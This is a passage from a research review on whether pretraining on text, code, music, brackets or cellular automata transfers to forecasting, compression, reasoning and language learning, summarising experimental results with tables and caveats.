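### Forecasting time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity use, and forecasting means predicting its next values. Language models also predict what comes next in a sequence, so several groups built forecasting systems around them. These systems typically cut the series into short segments, convert the segments into vectors, and pass those through the model.

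In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan and colleagues (2024) took three forecasting systems built on language models and either removed the language model or replaced it with a single attention layer. Forecasts did not get worse, and in most cases they improved. The language models also did not help when training data was scarce.

Tan and colleagues also compared networks that started from pretrained or random weights, which were then either trained or frozen. The trained network with random starting weights had the lowest error in 28 of 64 comparisons, the two pretrained networks in 17 each, and the frozen random network in 2. The errors usually differed by only a few per cent. Pretraining therefore gave an advantage among the frozen networks but not among the trained ones.

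In experiments with little training data, *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. The pretrained networks' error kept falling long after the randomly initialised networks' error had levelled off, and the gap remained across model sizes and ways of converting numbers into tokens.

Tan and colleagues mainly tested whether a forecasting system needs a language model at all, while the later experiments compared two starting points for the same network. Both findings could hold, because text pretraining could improve a large transformer without making it better than a much simpler forecaster. But the results still partly disagree, because Tan and colleagues also compared starting points and found no benefit from pretraining. The most likely reasons are differences in the amount of data and in how the randomly initialized networks were tuned.

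### Compressing images and sound

A model that predicts well can also compress files. Suppose a model reads a file one byte at a time and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32 to the three bytes that come next. Arithmetic coding divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible bytes in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part assigned to the actual byte, and divides that part again for the next one. After three bytes, the interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/32 = 1/256 wide. Specifying a number inside it takes about eight binary digits, or bits, compared with 24 for the uncompressed bytes. The receiver recovers the bytes by running the same model and dividing the interval in the same way.

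In general, the compressed length in bits is close to

$$L(x)=-\sum_i\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which is the model's training loss measured in bits. Poor predictions make the file larger. A byte with a predicted probability of 1/1024 costs ten bits instead of the original eight.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this method in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) to test Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights that had trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the files it compressed. This makes Chinchilla impractical for compressing these files, but its predictions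 were still better than those built into PNG and FLAC.

Chinchilla was not trained on these files, and its weights did not change as it read them. It relied on in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of the input to better predict later parts. If a row of grey pixels begins 100, 101, 100, 102, a model can infer that the next value is probably near 101 without knowing anything about photographs.

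Here the pretrained weights supply a general way of finding patterns, and the information about the image comes from the image itself. Most other transfer experiments instead use the pretrained weights as a starting point for further training.

This ability seems to require a large model or varied training data. Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers on Wikipedia text alone, and these made image and sound files larger. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues found much the same in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024). They trained models with only millions of weights on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images, sound or mixtures of these. The models compressed new files well when their training data had included the same kind of data. The best result on sound, counting the model's own weights, was 49% of the original size, against 54% for FLAC. But the models generally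 transferred poorly to kinds of data they had not been trained on.

Chinchilla is larger than these small models, and its training data is also different. Its training text came largely from the web and included code, tables and long lists of numbers, which may have taught it to continue sequences that are not prose. Training a large model on ordinary prose alone would help separate the effect of size from the effect of the training text.

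### Results by kind of data

| Data | Comparison | Effect | Strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Frozen LLaMA block against no added block (Pang and colleagues) | +0.6 to +1.1 points on ImageNet | Beat extra layers with as many trainable weights, by 0.3 points |
| Images | Frozen language block against none (Gowda and colleagues) | −2.9 to +1.3 points on CIFAR and TinyImageNet; +14.6 with a misleading cue | Repeated runs, but some language models had also learned from images |
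| Images with random labels | GPT-2 against random weights (Luo and Shen) | 93.9% against 34.2% of labels memorised | Same network and settings, without separate tuning |
| Image features | Qwen3-0.6B against random weights (*Let ViT Speak*) | No gain | None passed |
| Questions about images | More reasoning text against a mixture chosen for language (Han and colleagues) | +1.3 points | Trend held with three image encoders in smaller experiments |
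| Image generation | Text added to a fixed amount of image data (*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*) | Lower loss | Beat images alone, but repeated letters helped more than web text |
| Time series | Language model removed or replaced (Tan and colleagues) | No loss of accuracy, and often a gain | None passed |
| Time series, little data | Text-pretrained against random weights (*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*) | Lower error in most settings | Random networks tested at several learning rates |
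| Image and sound files | Chinchilla against PNG and FLAC (Delétang and colleagues) | 43.4% against 58.5%; 16.4% against 30.3% | Beat specialised formats, leaving out the model's size |
| Image and sound files | Small models on kinds of data absent from training (Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues) | Generally weak transfer | None passed |

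## Does training on text and code teach reasoning that carries to new problems?

Chinchilla compressed photographs by finding patterns in the file it was reading. Reasoning problems also require finding a rule and applying it, so language training might help with them too. The claim that language models learn to reason from their training data can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different. It can mean that training on text helps a network learn symbolic tasks such as algebra, that training on code improves reasoning outside programming, or that practice on one kind of reasoning problem improves performance on another.

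### Learning calculus after learning to translate

In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBART on calculus problems. The model has 610 million weights and had already learned to translate English into Romanian. The researchers wrote each formula as a string with every operator before the terms it combines, so that 2 + 3x becomes + 2 × 3 x. The model then translated a function into its integral, or a differential equation into its solution. A program marked each answer by subtracting it from the reference solution and checking whether the difference simplified to zero.

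The baseline was a transformer trained from random weights, with the same number of layers and attention heads and the same vector length. Both networks trained on a million examples of each task. A program produced one set of integrals by integrating random functions, another by differentiating random functions and reversing each pair, and the third by integration by parts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

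| Task | Random weights | Translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrals, made by integrating | 79.4 | 87.4 |
| Integrals, made by differentiating | 83.4 | 92.2 |
| Integrals, made by parts | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| First-order differential equations | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Second-order differential equations | 39.9 | 17.9 |

Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that a model pretrained on translation did better than the baseline on two sets of integrals but worse on differential equations. When the models had only 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the translation model did better on differential equations too. Hernandez and colleagues also found, with Python, that pretraining went from helping to hurting as the amount of target data grew. But Noorbakhsh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the translation model after 15 passes through the data and trained the baseline until it converged, which took about 100.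 The translation model may not have finished learning the differential equations, which are harder.

They also report that pretraining cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 30. They compared their million examples with the 40 to 80 million in earlier work by Lample and Charton. But Lample and Charton's network scored over 95%, while the pretrained network scored between 86% and 92% on integrals, so the reduction at equal accuracy must be smaller.

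The choice of languages made little difference. Nine smaller translation models were each trained on a different language pair or direction, and none was best on every task. The experiment did not include pretraining on meaningless sequences, so it cannot show that the network needed language.

Text pretraining helped only slightly with unfamiliar kinds of integrals. After training on integrals generated by integration, the pretrained network solved 7.3% of those generated by differentiation, compared with 6.9% for the baseline. When the two types were swapped, the pretrained network solved 12.8% and the baseline solved 9.3%.

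### Can a text-trained network work out zero?

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested a more demanding kind of generalisation. They trained networks on arithmetic without the number zero, where the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. They then tested the networks on problems that need zero, such as 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

Researchers pretrained a network of GPT-2's size on web text filtered to remove arithmetic. They turned most numerals into words and discarded any document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45% of the original collection. The remaining text could still express arithmetic ideas in words, such as having nothing left or adding two and two.

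No network learned to use zero without examples of it, whether or not it was pretrained on text. Two open models with a billion weights, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, also failed when they had to learn new symbols for the digits. When 64 problems with zero were added to the 10,000 training problems, the pretrained network scored above 60%, and with 1,024 it scored above 90%.

To measure the benefit of text, Zeng and colleagues estimated how many zero problems an untrained network needed to match the pretrained one:

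$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{N_{\text{pretrained}}}{N_{\text{random}}}.$$

If the pretrained network needs 64 examples and the randomly initialized one needs 128, the reduction is 50%. The average reduction over five seeds was 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 56%. This is solid evidence that pretraining sped up learning, but weaker evidence that language was the cause, because the only comparison was with random weights and all the networks used the same learning rate.

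Zero may also be hard because it is at one end of the range of digits. When Zeng and colleagues left out each of the other digits in turn, the networks did best with those in the middle of the range and worst with zero and nine. In base 8, where the highest digit is seven, they did worst with zero and seven. A network can place a middle digit between its neighbours, but it has to extrapolate to reach a digit at either end. The experiment may therefore measure difficulty at the edge of the range as much as the discovery of a new concept.

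### Completing patterns in scrambled symbols

Both of these experiments changed the network's weights. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) instead gave already trained language models a few examples in the prompt and asked them to continue the pattern. Given "5 3 0, 3 5; 7 6 1, 6 7; 4 8 5," a model should answer "8 4", because the rule is to swap the first two numbers and drop the third.

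Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. They wrote the grids as rows of digits. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, solved 85 of 800 problems. Then they replaced the digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so that every 8 might become "falls" and every 2 might become "2010". The model still solved an average of 44 problems across five such replacements.

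Scrambling could have lowered the score because the model had memorised some ARC problems in their usual form, or because it handles digits better than arbitrary words. Mirchandani and colleagues also generated new patterns by combining rules such as reversing, shifting and repeating. Accuracy on these fell from 75% with ordinary symbols to 58% with random ones. Memorised answers cannot explain a drop on new patterns, so at least some of the loss comes from the unfamiliar symbols.

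Formatting also affected performance. Many tokenizers merge neighbouring digits, so the model receives "86" as one token instead of an 8 followed by a 6. Mirchandani and colleagues trace earlier near-zero scores on ARC to this problem.

The same ability extended to simple control. The models continued sine waves written as whole numbers from 0 to 100. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, they kept the pole up for longer when the prompt included their earlier attempts and scores. Unlike the Decision Transformer experiments, this involved no training on control. But Mirchandani and colleagues did not control what the models were trained on, so their results show that the trained models could find rules in unfamiliar symbols, but not which training data gave them that ability.

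### Does code improve reasoning outside programming?

Training on code could plausibly teach reasoning that carries to new problems, because programs spell out procedures step by step and reuse the same functions and variables in new combinations. Training the same network on different proportions of code is a better test of this than comparing a published code model with a published text model, since published models usually differ in more than their data.

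Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, did this with networks of 374 million weights, using five seeds for every mixture. In one design, they held the total at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added code on top. If $m$ is the share of code, the total in the second design is

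$$N_{\text{total}}=\frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m},$$

which gives 264 billion tokens when half the data is code. They also trained text-only networks on the larger totals, to separate the effect of code from that of more data.

Training on code helped networks turn sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", the formula must name the eater, the thing eaten and its location. The hardest test sentences used familiar grammar in new positions. On these, a straight line fitted to the results rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code, with the total amount of training data fixed. Petty and colleagues checked whether code had only taught the networks to close brackets, and found that it had almost no effect on bracket matching. Code also improved arithmetic, which peaked at 40% to 50% code when the total was fixed.

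But networks trained on more code were less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared root of several words, understanding indirect answers, and recalling general knowledge. These scores also fell when Petty and colleagues added code without removing any text, so having less text cannot fully explain the drop.

Across a wide range of other tasks, adding code to the training data made results more varied. It produced large gains on some tasks, but on the multiple-choice tests, when the total amount of training data was held fixed, the change in the average was not statistically significant. This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that code helps on balance.

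Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, found a similar trade-off with networks of 470 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens. Their reasoning score, an average over tests such as answering questions and choosing the right ending for a passage, peaked with 25% code, at 3.4% above the score with no code. (All these changes are relative, so a rise from 50 to 51.7 would count as 3.4%.) The score stayed about as high with up to 75% code, but with code alone it was 18.3% lower than with text alone. Scores on factual knowledge fell steadily as the share of code rose, by 3.4% with 25% code and 31% with 75%.

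The larger gain of 8.2% in the abstract comes from a different recipe, in which a network trains first on equal parts code and text, then on text with 10% code. Training on code alone before the same final stage gave a gain of 8.8%. The order of training seems to matter more than the overall share of code. Code quality also mattered. When verified programming problems replaced a tenth of a code-only network's training data, its reasoning score rose by 9%.

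### Code, or the explanations around it?

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, got a much less favourable result for code, partly because they defined it more narrowly. They sorted ten trillion tokens into seven categories. "Code" meant working programs stripped of comments and explanations. They put text that mixed code with explanations, such as a worked problem in finance, in a separate category, which they kept in every run.

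They then replaced the pure code with more of the other training data. The network trained with pure code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics than the one trained without it. The difference was negligible on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but reached 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47% on OlympiadBench. These are again relative changes, so a large one may amount to only a few points on a hard test with low scores.

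The network without code was also trained on more mathematics, so the result does not show that training on code damages mathematical ability. If code made up 20% of the data and mathematics 10%, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more than before. The experiment compares pure code with the material that replaced it, which is the choice a developer with a fixed budget faces. To isolate the effect of code, one would replace it with ordinary prose and keep the amount of mathematics constant.

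Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came from material that mixes code or mathematics with explanation. To test whether structure helps, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, then used the mathematical documents it labelled as code-like to replace some of the other mathematics. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, though scores on GSM8K fell by 6.3%. The selected documents were also about five times as long as ordinary MATH problems and had more steps in their solutions, so longer worked solutions could explain the gain just as well as structure does.

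Fine-tuning experiments are more favourable to code, but not decisive. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested 14 pretrained models under four conditions: no further training, or fine-tuning on code, ordinary language, or an equal mix of the two. Code or the mix gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks, but one of those two would come out best about half the time if all four conditions were equally good.

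An advantage from the pretraining mixture may also fade after fine-tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then fine-tuned them all to follow instructions. Across 20 tests, the average correlation between a mixture's scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.49 for models with 240 million weights and 0.59 for models with a billion. The mixture that scores best after pretraining is therefore only moderately likely to stay ahead. Correlations for single tests are much less reliable, because each is based on only nine mixtures.

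### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Changing the training mixture shows the effect of a whole category of data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find the individual documents that influenced a model's answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and five million documents sampled from the models' pretraining data.

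Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

$$\mathcal I(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L(x,\theta).$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal L(x,\theta)$ is the direction in the weights $\theta$ that most increases the loss on document $x$. Training on the document pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the direction that makes the model's answer more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves, which determines how far a given push moves the weights. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. In a check on fine-tuning data, removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

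Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions for each model with 40 reasoning questions on arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. The answer appeared in a question's 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain answers to some reasoning questions, but the documents containing them had little influence.

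The documents that influenced reasoning often demonstrated a method. For questions about slopes, they included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$, and textbook exercises with the same formula. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. It is a form of transfer because a method learned from one example can be used with new numbers.

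However, the transfer was narrow. Documents that influenced one type of problem mostly did not have a similar influence on another. For example, learning to compute slopes did not visibly help with linear equations. Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. This may explain the mixed results from changing the share of code, where adding more did not help every kind of reasoning.

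The method has important limits. It covered 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, and ignored fine-tuning and the attention layers. The sample could have missed any very rare documents the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

### Does practice in one domain help another?

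After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes out solutions to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics, code and logic puzzles suit this method because their answers are easy to check. Developers hope that a model rewarded for solving these problems will also reason better on other kinds.

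*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) tested this by training models on one domain and measuring their performance on the others. Training on code improved their programming but worsened their mathematics, especially in a model that had not first been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie, improved their mathematics but worsened their programming.

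The model had already seen mathematics in pretraining, and the rewards may have encouraged it to use what it had learned there, for example by working through more steps. The gain in mathematics therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned a general skill of deduction from the puzzles. Rewarding answers at random would help test this, just as pretraining on random tokens tested the value of Wikipedia for control tasks.

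Transfer between domains is just as uneven in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues compared a network trained with mathematics to one trained without it. The network trained with mathematics scored 37% higher on Codeforces, a test based on programming contests, but 17% lower on predicting what a given program does. Contest problems often require mathematical ideas that aren't needed to follow a program line by line.

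Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested whether artificial reasoning tasks help a small network write programs. Ordinary Python code always made up 70% of the pretraining data. Rubin varied the other 30% between programming instructions with solutions and 12 artificial tasks that involved skills such as searching, planning and tracking changes. Every network then had the same fine-tuning on programming instructions. The table shows the share of 164 programming problems that each network solved at least once in 20 attempts.

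| Instructions in the varied part | Artificial tasks in the varied part | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% |

A network trained on ordinary Python alone solved 16.5%, so using only artificial tasks gave no benefit. Combining a small share of artificial tasks with instructions gave the best score, but this beat instructions alone by only five problems, and each score is the best of ten checkpoints. The rise in score from no instructions to 75% instructions is clearer, and is unsurprising because the fine-tuning data came from the same instructions.

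Rubin's more useful finding is that a task can be easy to learn without being good preparation for another. Networks improved more with more examples on 10 of the 12 artificial tasks. But when an automatic scheduler favoured whichever data produced the fastest progress, it cut the share of programming instructions to less than 2%, and the resulting networks solved 2 to 11 percentage points fewer problems than those trained on fixed mixtures. Rapid improvement on the artificial tasks is therefore not evidence of better reasoning elsewhere, which has to be measured directly.

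### Why these claims are hard to test on current models

A test of generalisation needs problems that are absent from the model's training data, but large models train on trillions of tokens, and their developers rarely publish the data. Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that many common benchmarks appear in pretraining data. Developers can search the data for long runs of words shared with a test, but this misses reworded problems, which can still raise scores.

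Further training adds to the difficulty. Zeng and colleagues note that theorem-proving systems now produce and check much of their own training material. A model might therefore have practised on thousands of problems like those in a test, even if none of them appeared on the web.

The experiments above reduced this problem in different ways. Zeng and colleagues filtered the pretraining text, which gives the strongest control but is practical only for small models. Mirchandani and colleagues generated new patterns and scrambled the symbols, which works for any model but rules out only memorised answers. Their test cannot show whether a model learned to reverse a sequence from prose, code or similar puzzles.

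The same distinction applies to new mathematics. Zeng and colleagues mention a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems helped solve in 2025. A system cannot copy the solution to an open problem from its training data, but it can combine methods from that data. Such a result is strong evidence of useful reasoning on new problems, but it does not show that the ability came from a distant domain. We also cannot infer the limits of much larger networks from the failure of small ones to work out zero.

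It is also unclear whether high scores on later versions of ARC, including ARC-AGI-3, come from training on text and code. Keeping the test problems secret prevents a model from memorising them, but its developer can still train it on similar problems. To attribute a score to text or code, researchers would need to know how much the model had trained on similar problems, or train a comparable model without them.

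## Does training on music, brackets or cellular automata help a model learn language?

In most of the experiments so far, the network trained on text first, so a gain could come from something it had learned about words. Training first on piano music or strings of brackets rules this out, because that data contains no words. If the network then learns English faster, the cause must be something more general, such as a way of relating one token to another, or simply weights that are easier to train.

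### Music, code and brackets before Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested this in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each network on one kind of data, froze its body, then trained new word embeddings on Spanish. As in the frozen GPT-2 experiments, only the frozen body could relate one word to another.

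Two of the datasets were artificial languages made of numbers, in which every number appears twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. In the nested language, the pair that opened last must close first, as in 7 3 3 7. In the flat language, pairs can also cross, as in 7 3 7 3.

The table shows each network's perplexity on Spanish. A perplexity of 100 means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

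| Training data for the frozen body | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 514 |
| Random words, as frequent as in Spanish | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 170 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |
| Korean | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Training on music roughly halved the perplexity compared with training on random words, even though the music dataset was less than a quarter of the size. Flat pairs worked as well as nested ones, which surprised Papadimitriou and Jurafsky because many linguists regard nesting as central to grammar. The flat language is almost the same as random words with Spanish frequencies, except that each word has a partner, so learning to look back for the partner seems to account for the improvement.

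This comparison has two weaknesses. The distances between partners in the flat language came from parsed Spanish sentences, so its data contained some information about Spanish. The baseline networks had trained on random words, which may have made them worse than untrained networks.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, studied pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on other data before ordinary language pretraining. They used transformers and let all the weights change. The data that worked best came from k-Shuffle Dyck, a language with k types of bracket. Every bracket must close, but pairs may cross, so ( [ { ] ) } is valid when k is 3. In the ordinary k-Dyck language, pairs must nest, as in ( [ { } ] ).

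In one experiment, a model with 160 million parameters was first trained for 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, on a bracket language called Shuffle Dyck, and then on 665 million tokens of web text. Its final loss was lower than that of a model that skipped the brackets or one that spent the 500 steps on other web text. Longer phases of bracket training worked less well, and training first on random strings led to a higher final loss than skipping the first phase.

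With a billion weights, the network without brackets trained on 1.63 billion tokens. The network with brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion, including the brackets themselves, a saving of

$$1-\frac{1.10}{1.63}\approx 33\%.$$

This figure comes from a single run.

### Cellular automata and piano music

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which the same rule updates every cell based on its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used these automata to generate training data without any words.

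Each series of grids starts with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states chosen at random. A small network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours, and repeating this produces the rest of the series. Each grid is cut into 36 patches of two by two cells, and every possible patch has its own token, which makes a vocabulary of 10,000. With a start and an end marker, a grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 grids. Series that a standard compression program can shrink to half their size or less are discarded as too repetitive.

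Each sequence has a different rule, so the transformer has to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next patch. This is a form of in-context learning.

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million cellular automata tokens before training them on web text, mathematics or code. In their main comparisons, which used models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion weights, this pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. The models also reached the final perplexity of those without pre-pretraining 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner. On one set of educational web pages, the reduction in perplexity rose from 4% to 6% as the model and its training data grew.

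The gains in reasoning varied more from test to test. After fine-tuning, the network solved 37.9% of GSM8K word problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 36.6%. On BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, its score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. It did not improve significantly on HumanEval, a programming test.

Automata also worked better than pre-pretraining on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text, but this doesn't show that automata are better training data. The networks in these comparisons restarted their learning-rate schedule and optimizer between the two phases, and Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that such a restart made the text-only network worse. A fairer comparison would add the extra text to one continuous training run.

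Nomura (2026) tested piano music again in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, this time with transformers. Four tokens represented each note, giving its position in the bar, pitch, length and loudness. Pretraining on music lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 11.8%, and pretraining on music and then poetry lowered it by 17.5%. Poetry is language, so the larger figure doesn't measure transfer from music alone. Recorded performances needed a third as much data to match the best result from computer-generated tunes.

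Nomura's networks were tiny, with 33,000 to 400,000 weights excluding word embeddings. Without training on music, the smallest had a perplexity of about 420, which is very poor for a language model. The largest network trained on both music and poetry kept a 5.5% lead once training had levelled off. These results are hard to extend to networks thousands of times larger.

### Do the gains survive replication?

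Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiment with English and five other European languages. They used three network sizes, two tokenizers, four bracket languages and three seeds, and found that results varied widely between runs that differed only in seed.

The reported results for the smallest networks cover 48 combinations of natural language, tokenizer and bracket language. Brackets reduced the number of training tokens needed with all three seeds in 20 combinations, increased it with all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 22. If each run were equally likely to show a reduction or an increase, about 6 combinations would be expected to show consistent reductions and about 6 consistent increases. This calculation is rough because the combinations share some baseline runs, but it suggests that brackets tend to help.

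With Llama's tokenizer, 15 of the 24 combinations gave consistent gains, compared with 5 of 24 with Gemma's. The brackets are written as numbers, and Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the bracket 209 becomes three tokens. This may make bracket matching harder to learn, because the model must first solve the harder problem of reading numbers.

English had the most consistent gains, 7 out of 8, so the original result was not a fluke. The most dependable bracket language was nested 128-Dyck, though Hu and colleagues had found that the shuffled version worked better. With Llama's tokenizer, nested 128-Dyck saved tokens in every run for all six languages.

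### What better starting weights change

Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the automata experiments, using a model with 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Training on automata data lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed one setting, drawing the initial word embeddings from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1. This change lowered the baseline's perplexity by 9.0%, and the automata data no longer made any difference. They did not search again for the best amount of automata data under the new setting, so a different amount might still help.

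One possible reason is the size of the blocks' outputs relative to the embeddings. Each block adds its output to the embeddings, so an untrained block can have little effect when the embeddings are very large. Pre-pretraining may make the blocks' outputs larger, and smaller embeddings would have the same relative effect. A random body with matched weight statistics, the control from the retina experiments, would test this.

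Next, they varied the amount of text and tuned the starting weights for every method. Training on brackets and automata still helped a network of 336 million weights when it had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. With a billion tokens, the gain disappeared with the best starting weights but remained with the others. The benefit is real when text is scarce, but poor starting weights can make it appear to last longer than it does as the amount of text grows.

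Those runs added pre-pretraining on top of the usual training on text. When Stern and colleagues instead fixed the total amount of computation, spending part of it on brackets or automata never gave a lower loss than spending it all on text. This was true even when the network trained repeatedly on only 100 million tokens of text, and also when a network with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training kept the network from forgetting it but did not significantly improve its performance on language.

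### Larger networks and broader tests

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained networks for 500 steps on Shuffle Dyck, then on 21 billion tokens from each of four text mixtures. The average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense rose by 0.8 points for networks with 500 million weights, 1.4 for those with 1 billion and 1.3 for those with 3 billion. Using ordinary text for those 500 steps instead changed the average by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points, so the extra steps alone do not explain the gain.

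The advantage lasted in longer runs. On one mixture, a network with 3 billion weights scored 62.3 after training on brackets and 63 billion tokens of text, while the same size network trained without brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion tokens. A network with 7 billion weights gained 0.6 points on average. But on another mixture, OLMo3, training on brackets didn't help networks with 1 or 3 billion weights.

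These results are hard to reconcile with those of Stern and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured test scores, which can improve without a lower loss, but Stern's largest network did not improve on a broad set of tests either. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most conditions only once and did not vary the starting weights. Repeating their 3-billion-weight experiment with tuned starting weights would help settle the question.

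Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found the opposite pattern, a lower loss without better test scores. They trained small networks on music, artificial grammars, automata, proteins or random numbers, then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Music, grammars and the simpler automata lowered the loss most. In the best conditions, the networks matched the baseline with only about 60% of the usual tokens, including those from the first phase. But none of the data reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, where the differences were around one point.

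English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any other data, and it was the only first-phase data that reliably raised English and Dutch scores. This is unsurprising because English was also a target language, but it seems to contradict the experiments in which brackets and automata worked better than text.

The length of language training may explain the disagreement. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, compared the two kinds of preparation at several points. After 10 million words of English pretraining, the best text-trained starting weights lowered perplexity by 45% and the best Shuffle Dyck weights by 11%. After 300 million words, Shuffle Dyck had a lead of 3% over random weights, while the advantage of text had shrunk to about 1%. An experiment that stops early will therefore favour text, and a longer one may favour brackets by a small margin.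 (The early advantage of text comes mainly from an induction circuit, which the network would later have formed anyway.)

### Which properties of the data matter?

Some structure seems necessary for a large benefit. Pretraining on random tokens was enough to prepare a Decision Transformer for control, but it made language learning worse in Hu and colleagues' experiments and helped only modestly in Veitsman and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of Shuffle Dyck that matched its frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. All of them worked less well than the real strings, so this longer-range rule contributed something.

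The structure does not have to resemble grammar. Flat pairs worked as well as nested ones for LSTMs, and automata have no nesting at all. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected that crossing brackets would help most with languages whose sentences contain many crossing dependencies, but they found no reliable relation. Natural word frequencies matter little too. Veitsman and colleagues tried the same artificial grammar with natural and with equal frequencies, and the loss curves overlapped. (In their later work, *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compared nesting, crossing links and word frequencies in transformers, and crossing links worked best.)

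Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that useful data trains the network to retrieve something from a specific earlier position. They compared four kinds of pre-pretraining in models with 3 billion weights and averaged the results over the four text mixtures. MP-Struct Core is a bracket language with markers that show which brackets match. The repeat-removal task turns 1 2 2 into 1 2. The retrieval test measures the loss on a list of nouns that appeared earlier in the text, so a negative change is an improvement.

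| Pre-pretraining data | Ten general tests (points) | Grammar test (points) | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
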